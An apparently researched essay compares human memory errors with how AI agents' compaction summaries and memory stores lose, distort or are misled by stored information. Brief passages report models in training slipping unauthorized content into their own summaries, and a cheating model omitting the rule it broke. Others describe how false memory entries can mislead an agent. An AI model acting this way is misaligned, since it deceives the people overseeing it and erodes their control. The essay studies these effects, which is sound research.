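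In *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades* (1996), Bahrick, Hall and Berger asked 99 college students to recall their high school grades and checked 3,220 answers against transcripts. The students correctly recalled 89 percent of their As but only 29 percent of their Ds, and most of their errors raised the grade. Vanity may not be the whole explanation, because a student who got mostly As and has forgotten one grade would be sensible to guess an A. That guess would be the kind of inference from present beliefs that Ross described.

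Another psychologist, Martin Conway, gave current goals the central role. In *Memory and the Self* (2005), he argued that a person's goals and self-image influence which memories come to mind and how the person puts them together. Memories have to match what happened but also fit those goals and that self-image, and the two demands can conflict.

Compaction most resembles Martin Conway's account, since the current task strongly influences what the model keeps. The studies of compaction provide much less support for Greenwald's self-serving biases. Salle and colleagues come closest, suggesting that a model already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. In their runs, cheating began before the first compaction, but they did not test this explanation. One test would be to have a model that had not done the work summarize the same history. If it left out the rule just as often,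 self-protection would not be needed to explain the omission.

### A known reader and a replaceable writer

A model writes a summary for a known reader and purpose. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) includes a summary written by Composer, a coding model made by Cursor. The summary condenses more than 100,000 tokens of work on a video game into about 1,000 and lists the remaining problems for "the next assistant". Composer wrote it for its own later use, but worded it as a handover to another worker. People may sometimes read such summaries too, though OpenAI encrypts the ones its service produces.

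A summary can also influence its reader in ways nobody approved. In a September 2026 report, OpenAI disclosed rare cases of models in training putting unauthorized content into their own summaries (discussed in Willison, 2026, *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries*).

The summary also has to be short. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and found that the length of the compacted text barely changed. In one set of conversations, the summaries kept about 90 percent of users' conditions when the history was shortest, and a smaller share as the history grew. A longer history leaves less room for each condition, so part of the loss may have little to do with the model's goals.

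Developers can change the instruction that tells a model to summarize, and their choice affects how many conditions survive. On two of the three sets of conversations that Wang and colleagues used, replacing one existing instruction with another raised the share of surviving conditions by an average of 14.5 percentage points. An instruction written specifically to preserve conditions also helped, but on the third set it still preserved fewer than 40 percent of them. Nobody can edit the goals behind a person's recollections this directly, although a listener's questions can influence what the person recalls.

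A developer can even have a different model write the summary. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, write summaries for larger models that were trying to reproduce research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own, but GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18.

Using a different model to write the summaries can also improve an agent's results. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that summarized its work. The agent solved 50.5 percent of a set of programming tasks with its own summaries, 49.0 percent with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 55.5 percent with those of Qwen3.5-27B. The second premise depends on one individual both remembering and acting. When an agent has a separate summarizer, the record may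 reflect the beliefs and aims of a model that never does the work.

### Training a model to summarize

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write summaries that help it finish tasks. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior in its successful attempts more likely. Cassano and Rush trained Composer this way. Its summaries led to half as many compaction errors and used a fifth as many tokens as an untrained approach with a long, carefully written instruction. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, likewise trained summarizing and tool use together.

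In CompactionRL, the method Li and colleagues developed, a model attempts a programming task in a context window of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, it writes a summary, then continues from that summary and its last two turns. It can do this up to three times in one attempt. At the end, the attempt earns a reward if the solution is correct, and the same reward applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including the summaries.

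Two adjustments make this work better. The first is to give every token equal weight in training, as Li and colleagues do, because a summary is much shorter than the stretches of work around it. If each stretch and each summary had equal weight instead, attempts with more compactions would count for more.

The second adjustment accounts for timing. A separate model, the critic, predicts how well an attempt will turn out, and training uses the difference between this prediction and the actual result. The earlier a summary is written, the harder it is to judge its effect on the final result. Li and colleagues therefore multiply its training signal by (γλ)<sup>N</sup>, where *N* is the number of tokens the model writes in later stretches and γλ is a number slightly below 1. If γλ is 0.9999 and the model writes 10,000 more tokens, the signal shrinks to about 37 percent. Without this correction,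 training would treat the final result as if it came immediately after each stretch.

The table shows the percentage of tasks two models solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Both models used compaction during the tests.

| | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench |
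|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Trained without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| Trained with compaction, but not on the summaries themselves | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

The last two rows show that training on the summaries adds less than 2 points on SWE-bench and between 4 and 8 points on Terminal-Bench. The company behind the GLM models has since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

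### Success and accuracy

Li and colleagues gave no separate reward for the quality of a summary because a hand-designed standard might miss the details that matter for continuing the task. A summary therefore earns the full reward if the solution turns out to be correct and nothing if the attempt fails, however accurately it describes the past. If Ruth's agent earned its reward for every photograph it uploaded, forgetting the nephew's letter would not reduce its reward.

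In practice, though, accurate summaries often help a model succeed. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.52 for the model trained with CompactionRL and 3.30 for the model trained without compaction, a difference of 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42). Scores for preserving the task's requirements improved most, from 3.67 to 4.00, while scores for recording past failures improved less, from 3.38 to 3.48. This fits with a reward that depends on meeting the requirements, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

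Evolution presumably didn't reward people for accurate recall itself either, so human memory differs here only in degree. But a developer can choose a different reward. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) rewards a summary if the model then behaves as it would have with the full history. After each summary, the method compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens with the summary (*p*) and with the full history (*q*). For each token the model writes, the difference is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible tokens, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A larger total means a lower reward.

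As a simplified case, suppose the museum agent can only upload the harbor photographs or wait. With the full history, it would upload them 10 percent of the time. If the summary without the condition raises this to 90 percent, the difference is 0.9 log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 using natural logarithms. If a summary that mentioned the missing newspaper raised it only to 20 percent, the difference would be about 0.04, so training would favor that summary.

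Jiang and colleagues added this reward to the usual one for task success. A small Qwen model trained with both rewards scored 4.6 points higher on research questions and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the same model trained on task success alone.

This reward tracks accuracy more closely, but it still measures behavior. The comparison for each summary ends at the next compaction, so the reward doesn't directly favor keeping a condition that matters only after that. And if the model would have ignored Ruth's condition even with the full history, leaving it out of the summary doesn't lower the reward.

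### Coming to believe a tuned account

Defenders of the comparison can reply that people also shape their accounts for a known audience and then come to believe them. In *"Saying Is Believing"* (Higgins and Rholes, 1978), participants read about a man whose behavior was partly ambiguous, so that a reader might call him either persistent or stubborn. They then described him to someone who supposedly either liked or disliked him, and slanted their descriptions to match. Their own memories of what they had read later shifted in the same direction. Participants who knew the audience's opinion but never wrote a description showed no such shift.

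This makes having a known reader a weaker difference between agents and people than it first seems. But people do not always believe what they say to please someone. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, had German students describe a man to either a German or a Turkish audience. The students adjusted their descriptions for both audiences, but their memories shifted to match only when the audience was German. Echterhoff and colleagues concluded that people come to believe their own slanted account when they feel they share the audience's view of the world.

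An agent can go wrong without any such process. The students still remembered some of the original text, so they weren't relying only on their slanted descriptions. After compaction, the museum agent has only the summary, and nothing in its context window suggests that the photographs might still be under copyright.

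## Which findings about human memory errors carry over

An agent with a text store shares some causes of human memory errors and lacks others. If we know what causes a particular human error, we can reasonably guess whether agents will make it too.

Some human memory errors occur because memory traces may fade with time or, if reconsolidation occurs, change after recall. The words in a file do neither, so these errors should not carry over. People also fill gaps in their memory of an event with whatever would normally go with the parts they remember, and a language model can do the same when it writes or reads an incomplete note. Finally, people make errors when they trust a bad source, such as a misleading question or an altered document, and an agent that relies on its notes may be even more vulnerable to this.

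This is only a hypothesis. It would be weakened if agents made errors that require an unstable memory trace, or if they reliably avoided errors caused by gap-filling or misplaced trust. Many human errors probably have several causes, so each finding needs its own test.

### Misleading information after an event

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The students' estimates depended on the verb used for the collision in the question, averaging 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed" and 31.8 for "contacted."

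Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes a second experiment, which tested whether the verb had affected the students' memories or only their guesses. In it, 150 students watched a one-minute film that included four seconds of a multiple-car accident. Fifty were then asked about the cars' speed with the verb "smashed", 50 were asked with "hit", and 50 were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all of them answered ten new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group that was not asked about speed.

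Information that arrives after an event can change what people later report about it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. The effect was far from universal, since most of the "smashed" group still gave the right answer.

The question may have changed the students' memory traces, but a student with no clear memory of the road could instead have reasoned that a smash usually breaks glass. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) tested this kind of explanation by changing the answer choices. People saw one object, read about a different one, and then had to choose between the original object and an entirely new one. Misled people did about as well as people who had not been misled, which suggests that the misleading text had not erased the original memory. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the effect comes from damage to the original memory.

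An agent with a text store should show the effect if it comes partly from people accepting later information, but not if it comes only from damaged memory traces.

### Ten simulated days with corrupted transcripts

In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) ran an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night, the model read the day's transcript and its existing memory, then added, updated or merged entries. The next day it had only the memory, and its weights never changed.

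The memory also had a size limit, which Zou based on studies of how much people recall. It could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night, or 15 percent of a day, and 117,000 after the tenth. When the memory exceeded the limit, a program removed details, starting with the entries the model had rated least important.

Before each nightly rewrite, Zou corrupted 5, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the messages in the transcript. In some runs, Zou made plausible changes, either altering one or two details in a message or replacing it with one by the same speaker from an earlier day. For example, a question about which state produces the most peaches became one about cherries. In other runs, Zou put passages or scattered words from *Moby-Dick* into the messages.

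Zou wanted to test the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory that dreams distort recent experience to stop the brain from learning it too literally. If something similar applied to agents, corruption should have helped them use what they had learned in new situations. The experiment also resembles a test of misinformation, because the wrong details arrive after the conversation and before the model writes its memory.

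Zou ran each condition on three conversation histories and asked 84 answerable questions about each after the tenth night. The table shows the average percentage the agent answered correctly.

| Messages corrupted | Plausible wrong details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 5% | 76 | 78 |
| 10% | 71 | 77 |
| 20% | 69 | 70 |
| 40% | 60 | 76 |

An agent that simply kept the most recent messages, without rewriting anything, scored 14 percent.

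Random text did little harm because the model recognized it. Zou inspected the memory from one run with 40 percent random text and found 112 notes marking material as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*. The instructions for the nightly rewrite did not mention corruption. In a run with 40 percent wrong details, the memory held only one such note.

The agent couldn't recover an answer if every message containing it had changed, so some loss from wrong details was unavoidable. But for 67 questions, the corruption altered some of the relevant messages and left at least one intact. The agent answered 40 percent of these correctly. With random text, it answered 79 percent of 57 such questions correctly, compared with 75 percent without corruption. A plausible wrong detail therefore often overrode a correct copy in the same memory system.

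This does not mean that the model was especially easy to mislead, because choosing at random between an intact message and an altered one, with no way to tell which was right, would cut its score from 75 to about 38 percent. Its instructions were also to keep the newer version when something had changed, which would favor a wrong detail that came after the right one. Still, it could have recorded both versions and marked the conflict, but it usually stored the wrong detail as fact.

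The results support the view that misinformation can work without an unstable memory trace, but they don't settle how it works in people. Loftus and Palmer's students had seen the film and may have kept some memory of the road, whereas Zou's agent had only the corrupted transcript and its notes as a record of the original conversation.

The experiment also tests forgetting over time. Human recall falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With an uncorrupted transcript, Zou's agent answered between 59 and 89 percent of questions correctly when the information was one to ten nights old, with no downward trend as it aged. The size limit forced the agent to lose details, but the program chose which ones to drop mainly by importance, not age. Stored text does not fade by itself, though a designer could produce a human-like forgetting curve by deleting the oldest entries first.

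Corruption did not help the agent in new situations either. Each history contained 12 facts that the agent had to infer about the user. One user, for example, never had more than about 15 minutes at a time, so a helpful agent would split tasks into short parts. With a clean transcript, the agent acted on 64 percent of these facts in tasks like the original conversations and 53 percent in tasks unlike them. With corruption, it acted on 53 to 64 percent in the similar tasks and 36 to 44 percent in the different ones.

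Zou tested only one model, and a weaker one might have stored the random text. With three histories and wide variation between runs, the drop with 20 percent wrong details could be due to chance. Twelve facts are too few to detect a small benefit in new situations. The counts of notes about corruption come from a single run in each condition. The size limit was also fairly generous, removing details but never a whole entry.

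### Words that were never on the list

In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and McDermott gave students lists of related words. A typical list included *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream* but not *sleep*. In two experiments, with 36 and 30 participants, the students wrote down the missing word for 40 and 55 percent of the lists. When later shown individual words and asked which they had studied, they chose the missing words about as often as the words they had studied (0.98 to 1.11 times as often, by Zou's calculation).

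One explanation is that people keep the general meaning of the list and lose the exact words. Another is that the list makes them think of *sleep*, and they later mistake the thought for something they read, which is a failure of source monitoring. Neither explanation requires a memory to change after it is stored, so the hypothesis allows this error to carry over.

Zou's agent never said it had studied a missing word, with or without corruption. Claude could name the words missing from the classic lists, so Zou built new lists from data on which words people associate with each other. The agent saw the new lists on an eleventh day and took the test that evening and again after the next nightly rewrite.

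Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, a version of GPT-4, and got a slightly different result. They gave it 120 words from eight of the classic lists. It recognized every word it had studied, but it also accepted 11.4 percent of the missing words, compared with 5.3 percent of other words that had not been on the lists. Two small open models rejected all the missing words. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that the larger models tested on such lists were not fooled.

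Cao and colleagues seem to overstate how similar GPT-4.1's errors are to people's. People accepted words missing from the lists about as often as words on them, while GPT-4.1 accepted the listed words almost nine times as often as the missing ones. The classic lists may also have been in GPT-4.1's training data, as they apparently were in Claude's, which could have influenced GPT-4.1's answers in either direction.

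Zou says the agent didn't make the error because it can't read back a word that was never written to its memory. This is right as long as the memory contains the list. But if a tight limit had reduced the entry to "a list of words about sleep" and someone then asked whether *sleep* was on the list, the model might well say yes. Zou's agent had enough room to keep the words, so the experiment did not test whether the model fills gaps when the text leaves something out.

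Models can also confuse related items when none of the text is missing. Cao and colleagues tested the fan effect, in which people find a fact harder to recognize if its parts also appear in many other facts. GPT-4.1 studied pairs of made-up objects and locations, then had to reject new combinations of them. It wrongly accepted 16.9 percent of the new combinations when each object and location appeared in only one pair, and 52.5 percent when each appeared in 20. It recognized at least 97 percent of the real pairs in both cases. In a study of people that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9 to 22 percent as the number of associations went from one to four.

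The record stayed intact throughout GPT-4.1's test, so the model made these errors while reading it. A store with many similar entries could cause the same errors, although Zou's agent answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly on a much easier version of the test.

### Gaps filled while writing

Clearer cases of gap-filling come from models writing their own memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an entry about a woman who planned to start an academy and had people around her who supported her in general. The model recorded that she "is actively building" the academy and that these people supported her work on it, but the conversation established neither claim.

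This resembles the error made by the people in the first section who heard that a karate champion hit a block and remembered that he broke it. Nobody gave the model false information. It turned a plan into the action that usually follows one, and general support into support for the plan.

### Lists that someone else altered

A person reading an altered diary or shopping list is more like an agent reading its notes. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, studied what happens when someone secretly edits such a record. Students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a computer file. The screen then went dark while they counted backward by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, they used it to write down the words they had heard.

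The file was reliable for the first three lists. On the fourth, an experimenter added a word while the screen was dark. All 72 students in the first experiment wrote the added word down. The researchers later told them that a word might have been added and asked them to pick it out. Twenty-eight percent succeeded when the word was in the middle of the list, and 53 percent when it was at the top.

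Nineteen of the students wrote down the added word but gave it a confidence rating of zero, so they seem to have copied it from the file with no sense that they had heard it. On average, students were less confident about the added word than about the real ones.

False entries in the file became part of many students' own memories. In the second experiment, 40 students took another test without the file and said that 60 percent of the added words had been on the last list, compared with 66 percent of the real words and 2.5 percent of new words. The effect was smaller in a third experiment with 120 students, where about 48 percent accepted the added word without the file, compared with 70 percent acceptance for real words and 4 percent for new ones.

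These errors came from trust in a record, so the hypothesis predicts that agents will make them too. Agents may do worse than people, because the students had a second memory to check the record against. That memory was weak, but it probably explains why they were less confident in the added word. An agent whose store is its only record of an earlier session has no comparable way to tell that an entry is new. Its main protection is general knowledge, which let Zou's agent reject *Moby-Dick* but not a change from one plausible detail to another.

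*The Perception of Reduced Reliability in an External Store Reduces Vulnerability* reports that people are harder to mislead when they regard the record as less reliable. People who expect to keep a written record may also remember its contents less well. In *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko had participants write down lists of related words. Participants falsely recalled more related words that were not on the lists when they expected to have the lists during the test.

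*Memory Is a Derivation* shows that models can depend heavily on a single memory entry. On questions that needed the entry, replacing a correct version with a distorted one raised three models' failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points, with the rest of the context window unchanged. Removing the entry raised them by 93 to 99.5 points, so a wrong memory was nearly as harmful as none.

An agent can follow a misleading memory even when it recognizes the correct answer. In one case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), the stored examples always doubled the total when a problem mentioned Tuesday. A new problem mentioned Tuesday but asked only for the total, which was 61. The agent recognized that 61 was correct and still answered 122. The students who wrote down a word they had no confidence in did something similar, though they may have thought that copying the file was their task.

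### False records of a person's own opinions

Altering a record of someone's opinions might change their views as well as their memory. Psychologists study this with choice blindness experiments, in which people often fail to notice that a record of their own choice has changed. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then handed them the other photograph as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and they gave reasons for choices they had not made.

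The effect extends to moral and political opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick survey form to reverse people's answers to moral questions, and 69 percent missed at least one of two reversals. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked 113 people 12 questions on which the left and right disagreed (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). The experimenter secretly filled in a second form favoring the opposite side and stuck it over the first. People corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they discussed. Afterward, their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points toward the false result on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points toward the real result among people whose answers had not been altered.

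A change in attitude measured a few minutes later could come from people trying to seem consistent. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) therefore also tested people about a week later. They had 140 participants rate political statements on a tablet, and the tablet moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants then reviewed these two answers and two unaltered ones with an experimenter. Half of the participants also had to explain each answer.

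Participants accepted 52 percent of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the same statements again a few minutes later, their new ratings fell on the opposite side from their original view in 73 percent of these cases. A week later, the figure was still 41 percent, compared with 12 percent for unaltered answers.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the false record, because people were more likely to accept changes to opinions they weren't confident in. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet altered answers at random. The alterations shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale a few minutes later and 5 points after a week. People who accepted a false answer shifted further if they had to give reasons for it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings.

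Choice blindness does not always change political behavior. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. People were also less confident in the altered answers even when they did not report noticing anything, so some doubt seems to remain, as it did with Risko and colleagues' word lists.

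### False records given to models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on language models within a single conversation. Wu had 15 models choose the better of two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. When Wu swapped responses on 50 people doing a similar task, they missed 91 percent of the swaps.

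The models had an advantage because their first answers, including their reasons, were still in the context window. When they first answered with only a letter, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still detected nearly every false claim. Models newer than those Wu tested may do better, but any model that starts a new session with a false note has no first answer to reread.

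Models also stick to answers they take to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model changed its answer 17.2 percent of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 33.2 percent when it could not. But in another version of the experiment, where the answer shown as the model's own was always wrong, the model rejected it 74.5 percent of the time. A false record probably has more influence when it concerns opinions or personal details, which a model can't check against what it learned in training.

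Researchers have begun to run such experiments on stored memory. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts the misinformation effect to test whether a memory system takes account of the source before updating an entry. In a related experiment, Alisch and colleagues changed agents' scores on personality tests by swapping their memories. But nobody seems to have repeated Strandberg and colleagues' full procedure on an agent, by giving it a false record of its own opinion and later testing it without the record.

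Ruth could try it with the museum agent. She would first ask it several times whether it prefers to keep duplicate photographs or delete them. She would then add a false note to a copy of its store, recording that it had given the opposite answer. In a new session, she would ask it to explain this supposed view, and in a later one she would ask about duplicates again. Finally, she would delete the false note and everything the agent had written since, and ask once more.

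The hypothesis predicts that the agent will often accept the note but return to its original answer once all the text is gone, because its weights have not changed. People's views stayed partly shifted after a week with no record in front of them. The agent might appear to do the same if Ruth removed only the false note and left the agent's saved explanation in the store. In later sessions, the agent would read those reasons as its own and could keep the changed opinion.

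### How accurate people usually are

These experiments may make human memory look less accurate than it is. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) asked younger and older adults to freely describe real, verifiable events they had experienced days to years earlier. The participants forgot a great deal, but 93 to 95 percent of the details they reported were correct. Memory researchers surveyed had expected much lower accuracy.

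In *Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* (2020), Brewin and colleagues argue that psychologists have overemphasized memory errors. They think that people's confidence is a better guide to accuracy, and that false memories of childhood events are harder to plant, than many accounts suggest. Ost and Costall's criticism of Bartlett's stronger claims, mentioned earlier, supports their argument.

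Researchers who emphasize errors can reply that Diamond and colleagues' participants met no misleading information and could leave out anything they were unsure of. A witness facing a leading question may not have that freedom. Memory may be accurate in ordinary conditions and still fail predictably under pressure, so both sides can be right. Loftus and Palmer, and Roediger and McDermott, designed their experiments to produce errors, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often people misremember in daily life.

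Zou counted how many questions the agent answered correctly, which combines forgetting with error, while Diamond and colleagues counted how many of the reported details were true. Zou's 60 percent and Diamond's 93 to 95 percent therefore don't show that agents remember worse than people. Also, few agents in practice will ever have 40 percent of their messages corrupted. The experiments are a better guide to which conditions cause errors than to how common the errors are.

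The table compares the hypothesis with the evidence for each finding.

| Human finding | Likely cause | Expected with text? | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall makes a memory unstable | Unstable trace | No | Reading a file leaves it unchanged |
| Memories fade with time | Unstable trace | No | No decline over ten nights |
| People add what probably happened | Gap-filling | Yes | A plan stored as something already under way |
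| Misleading information changes reports | Misplaced trust, gap-filling, perhaps trace damage | Yes | Wrong details cut recall from 76 to 60 percent |
| People recognize related words they never saw | Gap-filling, source confusion | Only if the exact words are lost | Never with a text store; 11 percent for GPT-4.1 within one conversation |
| People accept words added to their lists | Misplaced trust | Yes | Distorted entries greatly increased failures |
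| False records of opinions change later views | Misplaced trust, then a lasting change in the person | Yes, while the text remains | Some models accept false claims in conversation; no full test with a store |

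## How errors build up when a store is rewritten many times

An agent may edit the same note many times. Each edit starts from the previous version, so small errors can add up. Bartlett saw this happen when he passed a story along a line of people. Cognitive scientists have since worked out, for simplified cases, what such a chain eventually produces.

### The mathematics of retelling

*A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) starts with one person who briefly sees a fish and then has to reproduce its width. Their perception is imprecise, so their best guess lies between the width they think they saw and the width they expected such a fish to have. This compromise makes people more accurate on average. But if each person's reproduction is shown to the next person as the fish to remember, the bias toward the expected width is repeated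 at every step.

Let *x* be the last version, *μ* the value that everyone expects in advance, and *λ* the weight on the last version, which is between 0 and 1. On average, the next version is *λx* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*. Subtracting *μ* gives its distance from the expected value:

*λx* + (1 − *λ*)*μ* − *μ* = *λ*(*x* − *μ*)

Each retelling therefore multiplies the average distance by *λ*. If the original was a distance *d* from the expected value, the average distance after *n* retellings is *λ*<sup>n</sup>*d*. With *λ* = 0.9, about 12 percent of the original distance remains after 20 retellings.

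Suppose Ruth wants the museum to keep deleted files for 90 days, but without her instruction the model would most likely write 30 days. The original distance is 60 days. After 20 rewrites with *λ* = 0.9, the period in the note would average about 37 days.

If the writer can also consult the original, the rewrites stop drifting before they reach the expected value. Suppose each new version gives weight 0.2 to the original and divides the other 0.8 as before, with 0.72 for the last version and 0.08 for the expected value. The new distance is then 0.2*d* plus 0.72 times the last distance. It stops changing at the distance *D* where *D* = 0.2*d* + 0.72*D*, so *D* is about 0.71*d*. Ruth's rule would settle at about 73 days.

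| Rewrites | Distance left, using only the last version | Distance left, with weight 0.2 on the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% |
| 20 | 12% | 71% |

The weights in this idealized calculation are invented, not measured from any agent. A model with the note in its context window can copy "90 days" exactly, which corresponds to *λ* = 1 and no drift. Errors are more likely when it rephrases, shortens or merges entries. The calculation also leaves out new information, which most stores receive between rewrites.

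### Chains of people

Xu and Griffiths tested their model by teaching two groups of students how wide the fish from a farm usually were. The average was 3.66 centimeters for one group and 4.72 for the other. Each student then saw fish for half a second at a time and adjusted another fish to match each one, and the next student in the group saw the adjusted fish. Both groups started from the same range of widths, but after 18 students the average was 3.20 centimeters in the group trained on narrower fish and 3.68 in the other, a difference in the direction the training predicted. Each average was lower than the one that group had been taught, perhaps because people already expected fish to be narrower.

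In this model, the correlation between one version and the next equals *λ* once a chain has settled. The correlations in the two groups were 0.91 and 0.86, so a *λ* of 0.9 is reasonable for people reproducing fish, but this is not evidence about the value for agents.

A second experiment gave similar results when the same person made every copy. Students later saw the fish they had drawn, mixed in with others so that they wouldn't recognize them. Someone who knowingly retells a story may still remember the original, which would keep the story from drifting, as the weight of 0.2 does in the calculation. This could explain why, in the first section, one person repeating a word list lost fewer correct words than a line of people did. An agent that has only its latest note lacks this protection, even if the same model writes every version.

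Griffiths and Kalish (2007) had already proved a more general result in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Each learner in their model starts with the same prior, a set of probabilities for hypotheses such as which language people are speaking. The learner hears some sentences, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences for the next learner. After enough learners, the chance of finding a given hypothesis in the chain approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner heard, because the prior affects every step and the original sentences directly affect only the first.

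The proof requires that all learners share the same prior and that the chain can reach any hypothesis from any other. It also requires learners to sample hypotheses at random. If they always pick the most probable hypothesis instead, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners.

The simplest version of the model has two hypotheses, and the same mathematics can describe a note that either contains a condition or lacks it. If each rewrite drops the condition with probability *a* and restores it with probability *b*, the long-run share of notes that contain it is *b*/(*a* + *b*). A rewrite will seldom restore a dropped condition, because nothing in the remaining text points to it. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is zero, the condition has a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 rewrites (0.95<sup>20</sup>), and it eventually disappears.

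If agents' notes behave like these chains, rewriting would make them more like what the model was already likely to write. The notes would keep Ruth's ordinary preferences but gradually lose her unusual ones.

### Chains of language models

Language models do show some of this behavior. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models passed texts to one another, and reports that the texts' toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved toward stable values over successive rewrites. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to estimate a model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it is given any evidence. This works only if the model chooses randomly in the way the proof assumes. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) gives a way to identify models that choose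 deterministically instead.

Instructions affect how fast a text changes. In an earlier study, 15 agents told to be accurate passed a message along quite accurately. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that the message lost its meaning significantly faster when researchers removed that instruction. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested chains of translations and found more distortion in longer chains, and often in chains with more languages or models. Restrictive instructions and less random output reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

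A need to communicate can also keep a chain from degenerating. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work by Kirby and colleagues in which artificial languages degenerated when learners only had to pass them on, but developed a useful structure when learners also had to communicate with them. Using an agent's notes tests them in a similar way if the agent notices when they fail.

The closest measurement of repeated editing comes from Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for edits that a second edit could undo. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merged them back together. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model had only the current documents to work from.

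After 20 edits, the documents kept 80.9 percent of their content with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 percent with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4 percent of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9 percent in those of about 10,000, so a short note is probably safer than a long file. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, kept only 14.7 percent, so newer models will probably do better. The edits were also harder than most updates to a memory entry.

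About 80 percent of the loss came from occasional failures in which a document lost at least 10 points in a single round trip (an edit and its reversal). In many other rounds, the document came back almost perfect. A single document therefore degrades more like the note that suddenly loses a condition than like the fish that gradually narrows, although the average over many documents declines smoothly.

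Researchers disagree about whether the damage should speed up. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster with each round of summarizing, because a stored mistake influences what the agent looks up when it writes the next summary. In Laban and colleagues' test, the damage slowed down. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percent in the first round trip. At that rate, 56 percent would have been left after ten, but 71.5 percent remained. The models had no search step through which an old mistake could affect what they read next, however, so the prediction could still be right for agents that search their stores.

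### Lessons that stop being useful

Zhang and colleagues, whose test of one store with several models was described earlier, studied lessons that a model writes from past work and keeps revising. To find out whether good experience could still produce bad lessons, they used tasks the agent had already solved or gave it the correct solutions. They tested several published methods for writing these lessons, using simulated chores, science tasks, online shopping and everyday apps.

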